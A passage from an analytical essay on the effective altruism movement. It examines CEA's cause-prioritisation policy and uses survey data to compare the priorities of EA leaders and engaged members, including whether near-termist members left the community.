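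So CEA settled the question it had left open in 2018 mostly in favour of the people most involved. Savoie would have wanted a different answer, since he had suggested that anything branded as representing EA should give at least 20% to each of existential risk, animals and poverty. But the policy does deal with the charge of underhandedness, because anyone can look up the split and the reasons for it.

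CEA does not appear to have moved away from existential risk at EA Global after Dalton's admission. Among talks on the three main causes, existential risk had 42% in 2018 by Labenz's count, about 56% across EA Global and its smaller regional versions in 2022, and 64% on EA Global's main stages in 2023. The categories and events differ too much to establish a precise trend.

### CEA's position since 2024

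Robinson described CEA's approach as "principles-first", meaning that it promotes ways of thinking, such as caring more about a problem the more individuals it affects, ahead of any one cause. When CEA had to choose between causes, he expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far. He opposed copying the priorities in community surveys, because members had not all thought equally hard about them and because he saw the community as CEA's team rather than its customers.

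He also said that most of CEA's funding came from the part of Open Philanthropy that builds up work on global catastrophic risks. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and CEA had to show progress on measures its funder cared about. In 2024 CEA devoted its Bay Area conference to catastrophic risks, partly because of the funder's priorities, but the following year's conference had no such theme.

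Robinson listed the views of staff and of experts as separate influences on CEA. A commenter doubted that these were independent of the funder's views, because what CEA can get money for affects who wants to work there, and the staff then decide which experts to trust. The commenter wanted CEA to tell newcomers when it emphasized a cause for practical reasons like these.

CEA has kept to this approach since. In March 2025 Robinson and his chief of staff published a strategy that committed CEA to principles first "rather than becoming an AI org". They added that CEA exists to serve the world, not the EA community. When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards advanced AI that year, CEA said its approach remained the same. Robinson and his chief of staff restated the commitment in early 2026 in *Building sustainable momentum*. By then CEA had merged with EA Funds, whose Animal Welfare Fund raised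 $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The Long-Term Future Fund was operating at a minimal level until CEA could hire someone to lead it.

Some people now suspect that CEA's "principles first" slogan favours the older causes. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) supports putting principles first but warns that people can use the phrase as cover for promoting "the classic mix of cause areas".

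### Whether anyone coordinated it

CEA was poorly placed to run a coordinated push, which would need people who agreed on the aim and could keep pursuing it. It had five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019, and by its own account its vision changed frequently. When Robinson asked longer-serving staff what "principles-first" had meant in the past, he found no consensus. Neglect also seems to explain some of the skew. Dalton said effectivealtruism.org had barely changed between 2017 and 2021 because CEA had little capacity to update it.

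CEA also funded groups outside longtermism. Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe reported in their 2018 reply to Savoie that CEA was finalising a $100,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship and had given $50,000 to LEAN. CEA had also given $75,000 to LessWrong.

The leaders also disagreed about AI more than people following a party line would. Some respondents in 2019 feared that the movement was focusing too much on AI. CEA surveyed 45 people before the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, and the 41 who replied wanted, on average, 47% of the movement's resources to go towards reducing existential risk from AI. Yet they had no clear consensus on whether to promote AI safety more than other EA ideas. They mostly agreed that EA outreach should discuss AI safety. But they also mostly agreed that most outreach about AI safety should leave EA out and that leading universities should have separate student groups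 for the two, a separation that people trying to turn EA into an AI movement would have little reason to want.

A separate anonymous survey asked the same people how much their organisations ended up deferring to others on priorities, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). Among the 23 who answered, the average was 2.1 for deference to CEA and 4.4 for deference to Open Philanthropy. The guests included staff of both organisations, whose answers about their own employer are hard to interpret, and leaders may not notice everything that influences them. The question also didn't cover newcomers, who were most likely to take the Handbook as a fair picture of EA. Still, the large gap suggests that if anyone was setting these organisations' priorities from above, it was Open Philanthropy, their main funder. Open Philanthropy supported more than one cause, and as of 2022 it was still giving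 more to global health and development than to AI, although its money for CEA came mostly from its catastrophic-risk team.

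## Whether leaders and committed members disagreed

In 2018, 80,000 Hours gave several possible reasons why leaders ranked global poverty so much lower than the wider membership did. One was that the guest list was skewed, and another was that leaders had heard more of the arguments. Concern about poverty is common, so newcomers tend to bring it with them, while almost nobody outside EA and closely related groups starts out focused on future generations. The movement's early publicity had also concentrated on poverty, and may have attracted people who already cared about it.

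The leaders might have come to longtermism for bad reasons. People who think of themselves as intellectual leaders have an incentive to believe things that make their movement look daring, and they may prefer a cause with a compelling abstract argument to one where they could make more progress. Some may turn away from popular charities to set themselves apart. Organisations may also hire people who already share their leaders' unusual ideas.

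Both explanations predict that people become more longtermist as they get more involved, so evidence of that trend can't settle which is right. But comparing the leaders with other committed members can show whether the two groups' priorities differed. The EA Survey made that comparison possible in 2019, when it first asked respondents to rate their own engagement from 1 to 5.

### Todd's comparison

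Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, used these ratings in *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community*, published in May 2020. About 450 of the 2,100 people who answered the question rated themselves 5, meaning they were heavily involved and perhaps led a local group or worked at an EA organisation. Todd compared the causes these respondents considered most important with the budget the leaders had drawn up in 2019.

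| Group and measure | Long-term | Meta | Near-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, average ideal budget | 54% | 20% | 24% |
| Members at level 5, top cause | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Members at levels 4 and 5, top cause | 43% | 24% | 33% |

Todd did not give the meta figure in the last row, so it is calculated as the remainder after the other two. Including level 4, which was for people who had, for example, attended EA Global or applied for career coaching, doubled the group to about 900. Todd thought the differences from the leaders were still fairly modest. People at level 3, who might listen to a podcast or go to local events regularly, differed more from the leaders. Their most popular causes were global poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%).

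Todd concluded that the leaders represented the movement's core well, and that the real divide was between the core and people who were newer or less involved. He put the core at 1,000 to 2,000 people and thought it would be reasonable to design EA Global around their priorities. That figure is a rough guess, which assumes that about 40% of engaged people had taken the survey. He based the 40% on how many staff of particular organisations had taken it and on an informal poll at CEA.

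Todd recognised that the comparison might be circular. If only longtermists can easily get jobs at EA organisations, most people who rate themselves 5 will be longtermists, whatever other committed people think. He therefore looked at EA Forum users, whom Savoie had suggested as a good proxy for the movement, and found similar priorities. This is a better test because a critic had proposed it and people don't need a job in EA to use the Forum. The result is also some evidence against the idea that longtermism is mainly a product of leaders' career incentives, although Forum users are as exposed to intellectual fashion as anyone.

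### Favourite causes and budgets

The bigger problem is that the two groups answered different questions. Suppose ten people all name AI as their top cause, and each wants to spend 40% of the movement's resources on it. AI will score 100% if we count top causes and 40% if we average their budgets. So similar percentages in Todd's table don't show that the two groups agreed. If the leaders had named their top causes, the long-term share might have been well above 54%.

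The leaders' 2018 votes for the best fund suggest that they were clearly more longtermist than the most engaged members. The Long-Term Future Fund received two-thirds of the leaders' votes, whereas only 48% of members at level 5, the most engaged, chose a long-term cause in 2019. Choosing a fund is not quite the same as choosing a cause, but both figures count first choices.

Much of that difference may have come from who was invited. After 80,000 Hours added staff working on poverty and animals to its sample, long-term work received 54% of the votes and near-term work 24%, close to the figures for members at level 5.

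Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, reported on a supplementary survey, conducted between December 2023 and January 2024, in which about 600 members said how they would divide resources among causes. On average, they allocated 29.7% to global health, 23.2% to AI, 16.0% to other existential risks, 18.7% to farmed animals and 5.1% to wild animals. Compared with the leaders in 2019, they wanted less for AI and more for global health and farmed animals.

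The leaders had also set aside 20% for meta work, which was not a separate option for members. Excluding meta work, the leaders' long-term share rises to 68%, against 39% for the members. Highly engaged members (levels 4 and 5) gave more to AI than other members did, but they still gave global health the largest share. The four-year interval probably doesn't explain the gap, since leaders surveyed in 2023 wanted 47% for AI alone, about twice the share members gave it.

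By 2024 the two groups disagreed less. The leaders' figures below come from that year's Meta Coordination Forum, and the members' from the 2024 EA Survey.

| Share of resources, 2024 | Leaders | Highly engaged members | Less engaged members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 45% | 39% | 30% |
| Near-term causes that help humans | about 23% | 30% | 46% |

On these figures, the leaders differed from highly engaged members by six or seven percentage points. The two groups of members differed from each other by nine points on longtermist causes and 16 on near-term ones. These figures support Todd's conclusion better than his own comparison did, because all the groups did the same task of dividing up a budget. But only 25 leaders replied, and inviting different people could easily have widened the gap again.

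### How engagement relates to causes

The divide among members is much better documented. In the 2022 EA Survey, Elsey and Moss looked at which causes each person rated highest. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to near-term ones. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. The 13% is not comparable with Todd's 24%, because Elsey and Moss did not count animal welfare as near-term. They also found a lot of overlap, with 26% of all respondents giving their highest rating to causes of both kinds.

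By the 2024 EA Survey, AI had caught up with global health as the top-rated cause. Engagement was by far the strongest predictor of people's priorities, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025). Highly engaged people rated AI, movement building and animal welfare higher than less engaged people did, and rated climate change, global health and poverty lower.

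As people become more involved, they seem to move towards less conventional causes in general, including animal welfare, and not only from near-termist causes to longtermist ones. That could be because they hear new arguments, or because the movement rewards people for favouring counterintuitive ideas, so the pattern doesn't help much in choosing between 80,000 Hours' explanations.

When Rethink Charity tried to predict people's preferred causes in 2019 from their backgrounds, memberships and routes into EA, its models explained only 2% to 15% of the variation, so even a strong predictor can be a poor guide to an individual's views. It also found that people reporting no engagement were keener on the long-term future than those who were mildly or moderately engaged.

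A survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause found that they considered global health and animal welfare more promising than AI. About 45% disagreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 25% agreed. In response, David Moss examined the EA Survey answers of more than 500 people working at EA organisations and 800 doing direct work on a cause. Both groups gave the highest priority to AI and biosecurity, with global poverty and animal welfare some way behind.

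The questions may explain part of the conflict, since a person can call every cause promising but can't give most of the money to more than one. Moss also had a much larger sample, and one of the other survey's researchers said they would give his results more weight in deciding what to do. Neither survey suggests that committed members have a consensus on longtermism.

### Who counts as committed

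Some readers objected to treating engagement as a measure of commitment. Grayden, a commenter on Elsey and Moss's results, pointed out that the engagement scale favours people who work directly for EA organisations over those who donate or have careers elsewhere. Someone at an ordinary global health charity might therefore rate themselves as less engaged despite being just as committed. Because the Leaders Forum's guest list had a similar bias, Grayden also objected to citing the leaders' lack of interest in global health as a reason to give it less priority.

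Moss strongly agreed that engagement was not the same as commitment or impact. But he had found the same tilt towards longtermism with other measures, including whether people had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to give away a tenth of their income. He thought the pledge result was perhaps the most surprising. Giving that much shows commitment and doesn't require a job in the movement, so the pattern can't be due only to how the engagement scale describes its top level.

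Another commenter, Devon Fritz, thought that money explained much of the support for longtermism. Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of the funding for meta work, and most of it went to longtermist projects. Fritz argued that this disadvantage made global health's continued popularity more impressive. Moss agreed that near-term causes would lead on almost every measure if one divided support for longtermism by its three- or fourfold advantage in funding. But he doubted that influence rose in proportion to money, and guessed that much of the shift towards longtermism came from the backing of prominent people and organisations. If he is right, the leaders partly caused the members' agreement with them, so that agreement isn't independent evidence that the leaders were right.

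### Whether dissenters had left

Denise Melchin raised a different objection to Todd's analysis. As longtermism became dominant, people who did not share it might have stopped identifying with EA, or started describing themselves as less engaged, without changing their donations or careers. The remaining core would then agree with the leaders because the people who disagreed were no longer in it. Comparing respondents by how long they had been involved would not solve this, since the survey would include only the long-standing members who had stayed.

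The commenter on Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe's post who had predicted such departures in 2018 was sympathetic to person-affecting views. On these views, roughly, creating additional happy people does not in itself make the world better, which undercuts much of the case for longtermism.

Todd accepted that departures might be a factor, but he thought this meant the movement was losing people because its core favoured unusual causes, rather than that its leaders misrepresented that core. He knew far more people who had converted to longtermism than had left over it. A critic replied that if the leaders had changed the community's priorities, the agreement was a reason for remorse rather than celebration. Todd said he was not taking a position on how much representativeness mattered, and that decisions about the future should focus on the community as it was now.

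A plausible number of departures could have made a difference. By Todd's percentages, about 216 people at level 5 favoured a long-term cause and 108 a near-term one. For departures alone to explain that lead, half of the near-term supporters who would otherwise have been at level 5 must have left or become less involved, with no losses among long-term supporters. For levels 4 and 5 together, the required share is just under a quarter.

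Moss answered Melchin with data going back to 2017. Among all EA Survey respondents, support for long-term causes had grown and support for global poverty had fallen, although poverty still had over 50% more support than AI. EA Forum users, about a fifth of the sample, had changed less and had been closer to the leaders' priorities throughout. Departures after 2017 therefore can't explain most of the agreement between Forum users and leaders. Moss thought it quite possible that people had been leaving since before the comparable data began.

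He also pointed to people who had changed their minds. In the 2019 EA Survey, Rethink Charity found that 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining. Of those who switched, 57% moved away from global poverty and 54% moved to the long-term future. Among everyone who chose the long-term future as their broad cause, 55% had switched since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. These figures cover only people who stayed long enough to take the survey.

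The surveys also do not show why people switched. One commenter on Todd's post might have looked like a convert to longtermism but was agnostic and had put the community's preferences first. The commenter suspected that others felt they had to appear longtermist to keep their access to the community. Another commenter had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 but had not known how to act on it until much later.

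### What is known about people who left

To separate conversion from departure, researchers would need to record people's causes when they join and follow the same people for years, including those who stop answering EA surveys. As a partial substitute, Moss has suggested estimating how often near-termists convert, calculating how many should remain in each year's intake if nobody left, and comparing that number with the survey. A shortfall would suggest that near-termists had left at a higher rate than others, though he warned that the method had many complications.

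The evidence is indirect. In the 2019 EA Survey, 18% of respondents said their interest in EA had fallen over the past year. The most common reason was being too busy (18%), followed by a mismatch over causes (12%). About 27% of respondents knew someone who had disengaged, but they most often attributed this to a lack of interest in EA's ideas or bad experiences with other members. In a later EA Survey analysis, people who favoured longtermist causes more strongly were also more satisfied with the community, though the correlation was modest (0.25).

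Disagreement over causes featured more prominently in the supplementary survey of late 2023, a year after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. According to *Updates on community health survey results*, 39% of respondents had become at least slightly less engaged over the past year. Among people who gave a reason for being dissatisfied with EA, 22% cited its choice of causes as a very important reason and 16% cited an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Similar shares cited leadership (20%) and scandals (18%). Cause priorities were therefore making some people unhappy and may have driven some away, but there is still no good estimate of how many committed near-termists had already left when Todd compared the core with its leaders.
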